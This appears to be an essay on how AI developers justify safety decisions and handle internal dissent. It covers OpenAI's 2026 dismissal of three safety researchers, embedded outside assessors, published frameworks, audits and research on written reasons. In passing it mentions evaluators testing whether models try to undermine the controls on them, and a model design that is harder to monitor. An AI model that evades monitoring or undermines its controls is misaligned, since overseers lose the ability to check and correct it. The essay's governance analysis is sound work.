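In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or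 speaking out" but did not describe what each person had done.

The claim that OpenAI dismissed someone for talking to METR comes from Korbak. He said the company told him, orally and not in writing, that it was for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed because she had accessed an executive's email.

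Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. She then clicked on a sensitive message by accident, they wrote, and reported this within minutes. They also wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on a new model design that was harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

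Part of the dispute is about what the rules were. OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies". They reply that nobody had handled an investigation like this before, and that the company was writing the rules as it went along. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules as they stood during the investigation, which would reveal nothing private about the researchers. It may have good reasons to keep the rest of its evidence confidential, such as protecting other employees or preparing for a lawsuit.

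The researchers also complained that colleagues were passing around an allegation about a board-level memo, and that OpenAI had never raised this allegation with them. If that is true, they had less opportunity to answer the case against them than a losing party in court has. Their account is also one-sided, and someone who broke a rule may sincerely believe that he followed it.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues more broadly that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants to. Two days before news of the dismissals broke, OpenAI had signed a White House accord that committed it to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. All three writers help whistleblowers, so they come to the dispute with a view, and the timing doesn't prove a motive. But they are right that OpenAI holds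 nearly all the evidence needed to judge its explanation.

The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever side is right, because staff don't know exactly why their colleagues were dismissed. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That is their impression, not a survey finding, and sources at both companies evidently still talked to Axios the following month. Fear may affect whether employees give their names more than whether they talk. Korbak and his co-authors asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which is a sensible request and would help in any case.

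### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer and can see internal material, and so might hear about disagreements that don't appear in system cards.

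Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

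The most important rule for disagreement covers what assessors learn by talking to employees. Apollo may publish this information only if OpenAI officially confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable.

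Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that two colleagues thought a test was too short. Apollo first asks OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can search for other evidence, and it might find records showing that the results were still changing on the last day of testing. It could then publish the flaw in the test. But without a document independently proving that anyone had objected, all it could report about the objection is that OpenAI had declined an attestation, and readers would not know what information was missing.

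The rule has a reasonable justification. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and an evaluator who spends four months in an office will hear plenty of both. If evaluators could publish any remark, cautious managers would keep them away from staff. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over information about disagreement, which is especially hard to confirm by other means because objections made in conversation, unlike a model's behaviour, leave no traces in logs that an evaluator can examine.

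Other terms make it harder for Apollo to hear about objections. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a list of employees approved to talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would deter anyone who wanted to raise an objection discreetly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where she would expect to see what staff are telling one another.

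OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and the company has a process for giving statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

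Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its assessors' access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls what its report says, apart from redactions, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, which OpenAI joined voluntarily, but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised in September.

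Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models, the subject that worried the employees in the Axios story. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee could therefore learn about a dispute over an unreleased model without the public hearing of it.

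Apollo could make the attestation rule more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused. One refusal in 30 requests would suggest that OpenAI had something to hide or a reason for caution in that case. If OpenAI refused nearly all of them, readers would learn mainly that it is generally unwilling to attest.

### Which disagreements leak

Leaking is risky, so people usually leak only what seems important enough to justify the risk, and a reporter also has to find it interesting. A fear that a model is too dangerous ever to release easily meets both conditions, while an argument over whether testing should last three weeks or nine probably meets neither, even though the length of testing might matter more to the next decision.

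Leaks also favour one side of the argument. Employees who think the company is being reckless can tell themselves that the public needs to know, so they have more reason to call a journalist than colleagues who think it is holding back a useful model for no good reason. When OpenAI halted part of its work on Astra in August, some staff may well have thought the halt excessive. Their arguments would have helped anyone judge whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but the company's announcements did not include them.

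Internal objections come to light after failures. After the Hugging Face attack, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had earlier warned of weak security. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update after withdrawing it. People who raise false alarms don't usually publicize them later, so anyone who relied on such stories would conclude that internal critics are nearly always right.

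In the five-to-two example, a leak would probably produce a headline about safety advisers who opposed the release. The story might not mention that the test results had stopped changing on day twelve, which is the majority's best argument. If the model turned out harmless, there might be no story. A formal record made before the release would contain the objection, the reply and the date, and the company would have to keep it whether or not the dissenters proved right.

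Such a record would also help embedded assessors. Under the attestation rule, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to report that an employee disagreed, unless it can establish the disagreement another way. A written dissent filed with the decision could establish it, but only if the assessors had access to the file and OpenAI did not remove the dissent from their report as confidential.

A recorded dissent wouldn't replace the unofficial routes. Coxon objected to the whole enterprise, and the billing engineer from the earlier example has no recognised part in a release. Leaks and resignations also remain important when the official process is itself the problem, since a person who suspects executives of hiding test results would be foolish to complain to them. A company that introduced a formal record could be tempted to treat anyone who still talked to a reporter as disloyal.

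The record wouldn't protect dissenters' jobs either without separate protection from the company or the law. It might make an unfair dismissal easier to challenge, because dissenters could show what they wrote and when. But an employer can always give another reason, as outsiders found in October when they tried to work out why OpenAI had dismissed three people.

A leak may not show how many of a developer's advisers share the source's view. The developer could address this without publishing any dissents by reporting each year how many safety decisions its advisers considered, how many drew a written objection, and, of those objections, how many argued for more caution and how many for less. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published such figures for 2026, readers of the Axios story would have had some idea whether its sources spoke for most of the people who advise on releases or only a few.

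## Whether publication makes developers accountable

Yearly figures on written objections would show how divided a developer's advisers were, but would not give any reader the power to act on it. Supporters of publication often argue that it makes a company accountable for its decisions. Whether they are right depends on what accountability means and who the readers are.

### What accountability requires

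In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, his word for whoever the actor answers to. The forum may be a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or pressure to resign, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can only expose bad administration and recommend improvements, leaving a parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens held that some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

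Publication alone does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine what an organisation publishes. Bovens called transparency a very important prerequisite for accountability, because it can give a forum the information it needs. He did not count propaganda or information addressed to the general public as accountability.

OpenAI's posts about Astra fall somewhere in between. The company had promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so it had some obligation, though a self-imposed one. But no reader could make it reveal which "signals" had led to the August pause. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have demanded an answer, and the board could have reversed the decision. The committee is therefore a forum in the full sense, but it is inside the company.

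### The argument for publishing

The case that developers should publish their reasons for the sake of accountability rests on four claims:

1. Safety decisions put people outside the company at risk.
2. Anyone who puts others at risk owes them a justification.
3. If the justification is public, someone can tell when a decision was bad.
4. Someone can then impose a cost on the developer.

The claims about risk and justification are enough to conclude that developers ought to explain themselves, even if nobody can act on the explanation. Someone who rejects those claims but accepts the ones about detection and cost might still support a law requiring publication because it would work.

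Developers can hardly deny that their decisions put outsiders at risk, since they wrote their safety frameworks to deal with that risk. They can argue that a particular release adds very little risk because a rival will soon offer something similar, or that it reduces risk by helping defenders. Either argument may be right, but both are about the size of the risk, so outsiders have good reason to want to see them.

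When a developer justifies a safety decision by pointing to its rivals, that reason needs particular scrutiny. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that several developers measured their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold, for instance, applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. If every developer uses the others as its baseline, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the others to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

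### Whether a private company owes anyone reasons

The claim that developers owe outsiders a justification is more controversial. Companies sell cars, ladders and medicines that sometimes hurt people, and nobody expects them to publish a justification for each product. Legislatures decide which risks are acceptable and what companies must disclose, and courts award compensation to people who are injured. On this view, a company that obeys the law has done its duty, and a vague moral duty to the whole world would be impossible to fulfill. There is also a case for letting elected legislators, rather than the loudest critics, define such duties.

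This objection is strongest where the law already addresses a product's dangers. Legislators know roughly how cars kill people, but they know much less than OpenAI about what its unreleased models can do, and they cannot regulate a danger they have not heard of. Customers also choose to buy a ladder, whereas a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

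Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He would require a developer to examine the costs to the rest of society as rigorously as the benefits. The benefits should exceed the costs by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, because the calculation may be wrong. Independent people would then review the case for bias. In his ranking of evidence, only "vibes" rank below an argument for safety that outsiders never scrutinise.

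Saunders's principles support justification and independent review, but not quite publication, since a developer could satisfy much of what he asks by showing its case to a few qualified outsiders in confidence. Arguing for publication also requires a reason why the people at risk, or someone acting for them, should be able to see the case.

### The precedent of health insurers

The fullest argument that private organisations should give public reasons comes from health care. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness" for American health maintenance organisations, insurers that manage their members' care. These companies had to refuse some treatments and made money partly by keeping costs down. *Limits to Health Care* (1997) describes a "legitimacy problem for insurers": why should a patient accept such a refusal from a private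 company?

They responded by focusing on how the insurer decides. People disagree deeply about which patients should come first, and the framework assumes that they will agree more easily on a fair process than on principles, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work* explains. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, listed four conditions for such a process. These conditions would apply to AI developers as follows.

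| Condition | What it asks of an insurer | How far AI developers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Disclose the grounds for decisions | Partly, mostly for major releases |
| Relevance | Rely on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant | Hard to judge when the reasons are incomplete |
| Revisability | Change decisions in the light of new evidence and arguments | Developers revise decisions, but outsiders have no right of appeal |
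| Enforcement | Ensure that the other conditions are met | Mostly the company's own board, plus some new laws |

Relevance is the most useful of these for judging a published justification. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital, describes the test as whether "fair-minded" people would accept a reason as relevant. Such people want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another. They can still disagree about how much weight the reason deserves.

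In the five-to-two example, the company expects a competitor to launch a similar model soon. People at risk from the model could accept this as a relevant reason if it means that waiting would not protect them, but they could not be expected to accept it if it means only that the company would lose sales. A developer that cites "competitive conditions" in its justification could mean either, so it should have to say which.

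The people an AI developer puts at risk are harder to identify than an insurer's patients. A patient knows that the insurer refused to pay, has a contract with it and can appeal her own case. A developer spreads a small chance of harm over millions of people, most of whom will never hear about the decision, so individual appeals would make little sense for them. The developer could instead let outside evaluators submit evidence against a release and promise them a reasoned reply by a fixed date.

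Critics in the framework's own field include Rid, who argued in *Justice and procedure* that its conditions need to be specified further before they amount to a fair process. People also accept many policies that came out of ordinary political bargaining, such as the US Affordable Care Act, although the process fell well short of these conditions. This is a good objection to the claim that all legitimate power requires public reasons, but it helps an AI developer less, because voters can remove the legislators who did the bargaining and cannot remove a developer.

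Daniels and Sabin reported in 2008 that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and provider, was explicitly applying the framework, as were public health systems in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden. This is evidence that private as well as public organisations can use it, but not that it makes decisions fairer or patients more willing to accept them. Daniels and Sabin also expected open, consistent procedures to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. For an AI developer, acceptance would be a poor measure of success, because readers who trust a release less after learning that two of seven advisers opposed it may have understood the evidence better.

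### Whether readers can spot a bad decision

Few people can judge whether, for example, three weeks of testing was enough to rule out a dangerous capability. Most readers of a safety justification will not understand the tests, and those who do will often lack access to the model. If so, a company could publish a bad argument and be confident that few people would notice.

But a forum needs only a few competent readers, provided that others listen to them. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, are such readers. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more then checked all the scores. The team published a reason for each of the 780 results, so that readers could challenge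 the scores.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from things that at least one competitor had already promised to do.

The scores on individual criteria matter more for accountability than the total scores. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but all of them scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. Readers can therefore often check whether a company followed its decision process, but not whether it accepted more risk than its policy allows.

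Stelling and colleagues could also compare successive versions of a framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in its February 2025 draft framework. Grok 4, which it released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August the company published its final framework without the capability thresholds. When Google DeepMind revised its framework, it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and began allowing itself to justify a deployment by how little risk the deployment added relative to competitors.

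Neither change proves bad faith, since a company may drop a threshold because it was badly designed, or strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. Because the old and new versions were both public, outsiders could see the changes and ask about them. They could have learned more if the companies had explained their reasons, as Anthropic did at length when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

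These scores are a limited measure of safety. The assessors credited written commitments without checking whether they were any good or whether the companies kept them. The assessors disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The evidence covered 37 indicators, including test results, incidents and whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

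The two assessments do not always agree. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. The Index scored Google DeepMind well above Meta. The difference is reasonable, since Stelling and colleagues graded policies and the Index graded conduct as well, but it makes it hard for readers to tell which company is more careful.

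Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several members of the panel are well known for worrying about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The institute published only average grades and kept each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C+ means that seven people agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. The institute, which grades companies on openness, could easily publish the spread of grades without naming anyone.

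Both projects are good evidence that outsiders can find weak rules, broken promises and commitments that developers have quietly scaled back, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can find a bad release decision. To do that, they would have to check whether the evidence supported a particular justification, such as OpenAI's for Astra. They could start with the published refusal rate, but they could not get far without the missing standard and test data.

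### Whether the reasons become public relations

A developer that must explain its safety decisions may publish a page of reassurance that contains no information. Company lawyers and press officers know how to write such a page, and even a competent reader can do little with it. British companies have faced a similar requirement for decades, so there is some evidence of how companies respond.

Listed companies in the United Kingdom must comply with the provisions of a corporate governance code or explain why they do not. Shareholders are meant to read the explanations and object to poor ones. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, tested this on 245 large non-financial companies between December 1998 and June 2004. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions, such as having a majority of independent non-executive directors.

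Compliance was high, averaging about 85% over the whole period, and it rose every year. But companies gave no explanation for 17% of their departures from the code, although the code required one. Most of the explanations they did give were generic. Reuters, for example, wrote in 1999 that it had not appointed a senior independent director because it considered this "unnecessary at present". Only about two in ten departures came with an explanation that identified something specific about the company.

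GlaxoSmithKline gave one of the better explanations in 2002. It kept longer contracts for its executive directors than the code recommended, arguing that these helped it protect its intellectual property and compete for managers internationally. This gave shareholders reasons they could dispute. Arcot and colleagues counted an explanation as good if it contained specific facts that someone could verify, whether or not it was persuasive. That would be a sensible minimum standard for AI developers' explanations too.

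Shareholders seem to have paid little attention. Companies usually repeated the same poor explanation each year until they complied. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained itself badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. They pressed for changes only after the company took over a competitor and issued a series of profit warnings in 2004. It appointed its first non-executive director the following March.

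Companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more to investors than companies that gave generic explanations or none. Arcot and colleagues found a difference of more than 12% after adjusting for company size and valuation, but they did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true difference may be smaller. If even part of the difference is real, generic or missing explanations were a warning sign that most investors ignored.

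Shareholders had money at stake and could vote directors out, but they still did not read closely. Members of the public may be even less likely to read an AI developer's risk report closely, because they have less to gain from it and no vote. However, journalists and researchers are far more interested in the release of a dangerous model than in the membership of an audit committee, so more people may be willing to read the reports.

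Explanations have apparently improved since then. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2025), the regulator responsible for the code, reviewed 100 companies and found that those departing from the code increasingly gave clear and specific reasons. The regulator reads a sample every year and publishes its findings, which may help. But the FRC (2026) warned that investors and their advisers still treat departures with suspicion. As a result, some companies declare full compliance when another arrangement would suit them better, and then write boilerplate about it.

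Readers of AI safety documents could make the same mistake. If they treat every admitted doubt as a scandal, developers will stop admitting doubts. Readers would do better to save their criticism for a company that reports no doubts about a difficult decision.

British companies explain departures from a code that somebody else wrote, while AI developers mostly explain how they followed their own. A developer that writes only that it "may" do something never has to explain not doing it. A common code would fix this. It could start from the best practices that Stelling and colleagues found, each of which is already in some company's framework. Developers would be asked to adopt each practice or give a specific reason for not doing so.

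### Who can impose a cost

If an expert reads a justification and shows that the decision was bad, the company can still leave it unchanged. Outsiders cannot vote at the company's board meetings, and most have no contract with it.

Some readers have formal power over developers. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives published commitments some force, but it also rewards vagueness, since a developer can hardly break a promise to "consider" a pause. The EU's AI Office can penalise breaches of the AI Act, but it does not depend on publication for information. Publication mostly adds pressure from people with informal power, such as customers, journalists, legislators and the researchers a company wants to hire.

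That pressure sometimes works. According to Saunders, OpenAI backed down on non-disparagement agreements only after significant pressure from inside and outside the company. The story was easy to understand, and it angered employees, whom OpenAI needed to keep. An argument about whether test results had stopped changing would probably not have had the same effect.

The retreat from promises to pause is a more direct test of accountability because it concerned safety decisions themselves. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. They accused the industry of moving the goalposts and told Anthropic to reverse its change. But Anthropic still ranked first and kept its C+ from the previous edition. Its other practices may have earned that grade. Still, the result gives other companies little reason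 to expect a serious penalty for abandoning a central safety promise.

Anthropic may have been held to account even though nobody punished it. It gave its reasons, critics answered them, and some readers may have found the reasons good. For Bovens, accountability requires only that consequences be possible. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company avoided consequences because it persuaded its critics or because they had no power to impose any.

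A better reply to the objection is that the power to impose consequences on developers can come after the information is published. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California and the EU began to rely on them in law. Legislators would see from published reasons which arguments developers use and where those arguments fail, and a future regulator could hold a company to positions it had already taken. These benefits would come too late for anyone harmed by a model in the meantime.

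### Bodies that publish judgements about a company

A company can create a forum itself rather than hope that one will form among readers. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up. It publishes its decisions with reasons, including the views of dissenting members, without naming them. Meta has agreed to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it can reject the Board's wider recommendations.

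The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook (now Meta) suspended indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In May, the Board agreed that the company had been right to suspend him, but objected that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook settled on a two-year suspension. The Board could make this criticism because the company had published its rules, and Facebook acted on it because it had agreed beforehand to comply.

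Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, nevertheless consider the Board largely a failure. It decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, while Meta made hundreds of billions of content decisions. Each ruling applied only to identical posts in a similar context, so it settled very little else. Darmon and Reed also blame part-time members, rivalry between the people running the Board, and Meta's freedom to ignore its recommendations.

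They propose a different body for AI, a court inside each developer that would interpret the model's "constitution". In this document, a company such as Anthropic describes how it wants its model to behave. Users could flag a response that seemed to break the rules, and an AI system would sort the complaints and pass on the few that raised new questions. Five to seven full-time staff would invite written arguments from the public, decide those cases and publish their reasons. The company would use the rulings to train its models.

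The proposal handles scale well because a model can apply the reasoning in one ruling to many similar situations, which a content moderator's rulebook does only clumsily. It would also give outsiders a way to challenge decisions and a public explanation of the result, both of which Daniels and Sabin wanted. But the judges would be employees of the company whose model they were judging. Darmon and Reed defend this by arguing that the work requires technical knowledge and that outsiders cannot change a model's weights. They are open to adding outside members later.

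Their court would decide how a model should behave, such as whether it should report a customer who falsifies pollution data, but not whether the model is safe enough to release. A body like the Oversight Board may work better for release decisions than the Board's record on posts suggests. Scale would not be a problem, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and a small board could examine each one thoroughly.

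An outside board would need full-time members, access to the test results and a promise from the company to act on its rulings. It would also need to work quickly. Facebook's Oversight Board took about four months to rule on Trump's suspension, and in that time a developer might release another model. One solution would be to let the company release on schedule but require it to restrict the model if the board ruled against the release within, say, six weeks. That would not help if the harm occurred in the first few days of use, or if the company had published the model's weights, which it could not take back.

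### What outside auditors could add

Auditors could do some of this work sooner. The White House accord that OpenAI signed and a new Illinois law both provide for audits. How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors examine.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit, which check whether a company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, and whether it identified the risks correctly. Companies have found the first kind easiest to promise. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, an outside reviewer checked "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised annual external audits of whether it followed its framework.

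In the five-to-two example, a procedural audit would confirm that the committee met, that testers worked for three weeks and that the chief executive approved the release. The company would pass without the audit addressing the dissenters' objection. An auditor who examined the risk assessment would have to ask whether three weeks was enough, and might bring in new testers to find out.

Even a modest audit could compare a published justification with the company's files, which readers cannot do. The auditor could check whether the results really stopped changing on day twelve, whether the committee discussed the competitor's launch more than the statement indicates, and how many advisers objected in writing. Companies would find it riskier to publish a rationalisation if they knew an auditor would later read the minutes.

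An audit helps the public only if the auditor is free to report what she finds. None of the 12 companies had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all scored zero on that criterion. An auditor is not independent if the company chooses her, pays her and edits her report. The accord and the Illinois law will make more difference if auditors can state publicly whether the published reasons match the record, and the company cannot remove that statement.

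## Whether reasons and dissent improve decisions

Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer's published reasons match its records, the decision could still be poor. Many people who favour written reasons and recorded dissent hope these practices also improve decisions, but no study has tested this at an AI developer. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on students and judges, along with a study of US government contracts.

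### Judging a decision without hindsight

A good result doesn't show that a decision was good, because luck affects results. If the model in the five-to-two example turned out to be harmless, the majority might have read the evidence well or just been lucky. A reckless developer could also go years without a disaster.

A better measure of decision quality is how well people decided given what they knew or could easily have found out. This depends partly on whether they looked at the available evidence, gave weight to what mattered and ignored the rest, and partly on whether they treated similar models alike.

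The other part is calibration, or how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose an adviser says of each of 20 models that there is a 10% chance the tests missed a dangerous capability. If she is well calibrated, about two of them will have one. But even perfect calibration wouldn't make her estimates useful for identifying which two, so calibration isn't enough on its own.

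Developers release too few major models to measure calibration this way. They could instead ask advisers to forecast smaller events, such as whether outside testers will get around a safeguard within a month, and collect dozens of answers a year.

People who expect to justify a choice may think about it more carefully, and a dissenter may bring out information that the rest of the group lacks.

### Expecting to explain a choice

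Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments on how people think when they expect to answer to someone for a judgement. This expectation can reduce their biases, have no effect or make the biases worse. It is most likely to help when people learn, before making up their minds, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know and who will judge how they reached the decision.

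Tetlock, in *Accountability*, explained this by assuming that people generally want the approval of those they answer to. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest way to get approval is to agree. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend their position instead.

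Safety advisers at an AI developer will often know what their audience wants, for example when the chief executive has already announced a launch date. Tetlock noticed a similar problem in politics, telling Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters, who gauge public opinion. Publication might help, because regulators, customers and outside researchers want different things, so no single answer will please them all. However, a company may care about only one of these groups and write for it.

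Process accountability means judging people on how they made a decision, and outcome accountability means judging them on how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of judging the process, and notes blind spots in that research. The argument for judging the process is strong for AI developers, since the worst outcomes are rare and may come long after the decision. But staff may learn to produce whatever paperwork the reviewers like.

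Accountability may change how analysts think or only what they say they think, according to a discussion of intelligence analysts published by the National Academies. A director who reads a balanced safety assessment therefore can't easily tell whether its writers thought more carefully or only wrote more carefully.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* describes one in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Although the meeting was simulated, advertising staff work under commercial pressure, so the finding is a better guide to a product launch than most. Hall (2015) lists other cases in which accountability backfired, including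 wasted resources and flawed performance reviews.

A company could meet all three conditions without publishing anything. It could tell its advisers at the start that a director from outside the project, whose views they don't know, will question them about their methods.

### Judges who wrote their reasons first

*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) reports experiments on written reasons with working judges in China. The judges were given the case of a poor man who hit someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost a large amount of income. The law required the man to pay in full, but he could not easily afford it, and many judges sympathised with him.

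Liu had every judge give a verdict and write down reasons, in an order assigned at random. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first. Those who decided first were more confident, at 69% on average compared with 56%, although fewer of them had followed the law. Liu suspects that they used the reasons to convince themselves of a verdict they had already given.

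If an AI developer decides to release a model and only then asks someone to write the justification, writing it may do little to improve the decision.

A second experiment comes closer to testing consistency. Liu asked 145 judges to decide two cases. In one, three men robbed a woman, who chased them in her car and killed one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond self-defence. Some judges also read that she was an official, that the stolen money came from a bribe, and that another court would deal with the bribery. The bribe had no legal bearing on the killing, so both versions should have led to the same sentence.

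| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe | Average sentence, bribe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons first removed about three-quarters of the gap. In the other case, a theft, Liu varied whether the thief had a recent conviction, which judges are supposed to consider. The resulting gap stayed at roughly a year under all three procedures. Writing reasons therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact but not of the relevant one.

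The experiment was small, with only about 50 judges deciding the robbery case immediately. The reduction from writing was borderline statistically significant, and the reduction from waiting fell just short of significance. If both effects are real, a one-minute pause helped about as much as writing, and judges may only have needed to stop and think. Waiting a minute won't improve a developer's release decision, but waiting a night between the final test results and the vote would do little harm.

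In a later version of this work, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) studied what happens when someone else writes the reasons, as law clerks often do for judges. Delegating the writing reinforced the bias. If this holds for companies, the people who decide should write at least a first draft of the reasons before they vote, rather than leave it to the communications staff.

Developers should also be careful about letting a language model write their reasons. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a model writes the reasoning for it, and the judges revise the text. Liu and Li expect this practice to last. It combines the two arrangements that did worst in Liu's experiments, which were deciding first and delegating the reasons.

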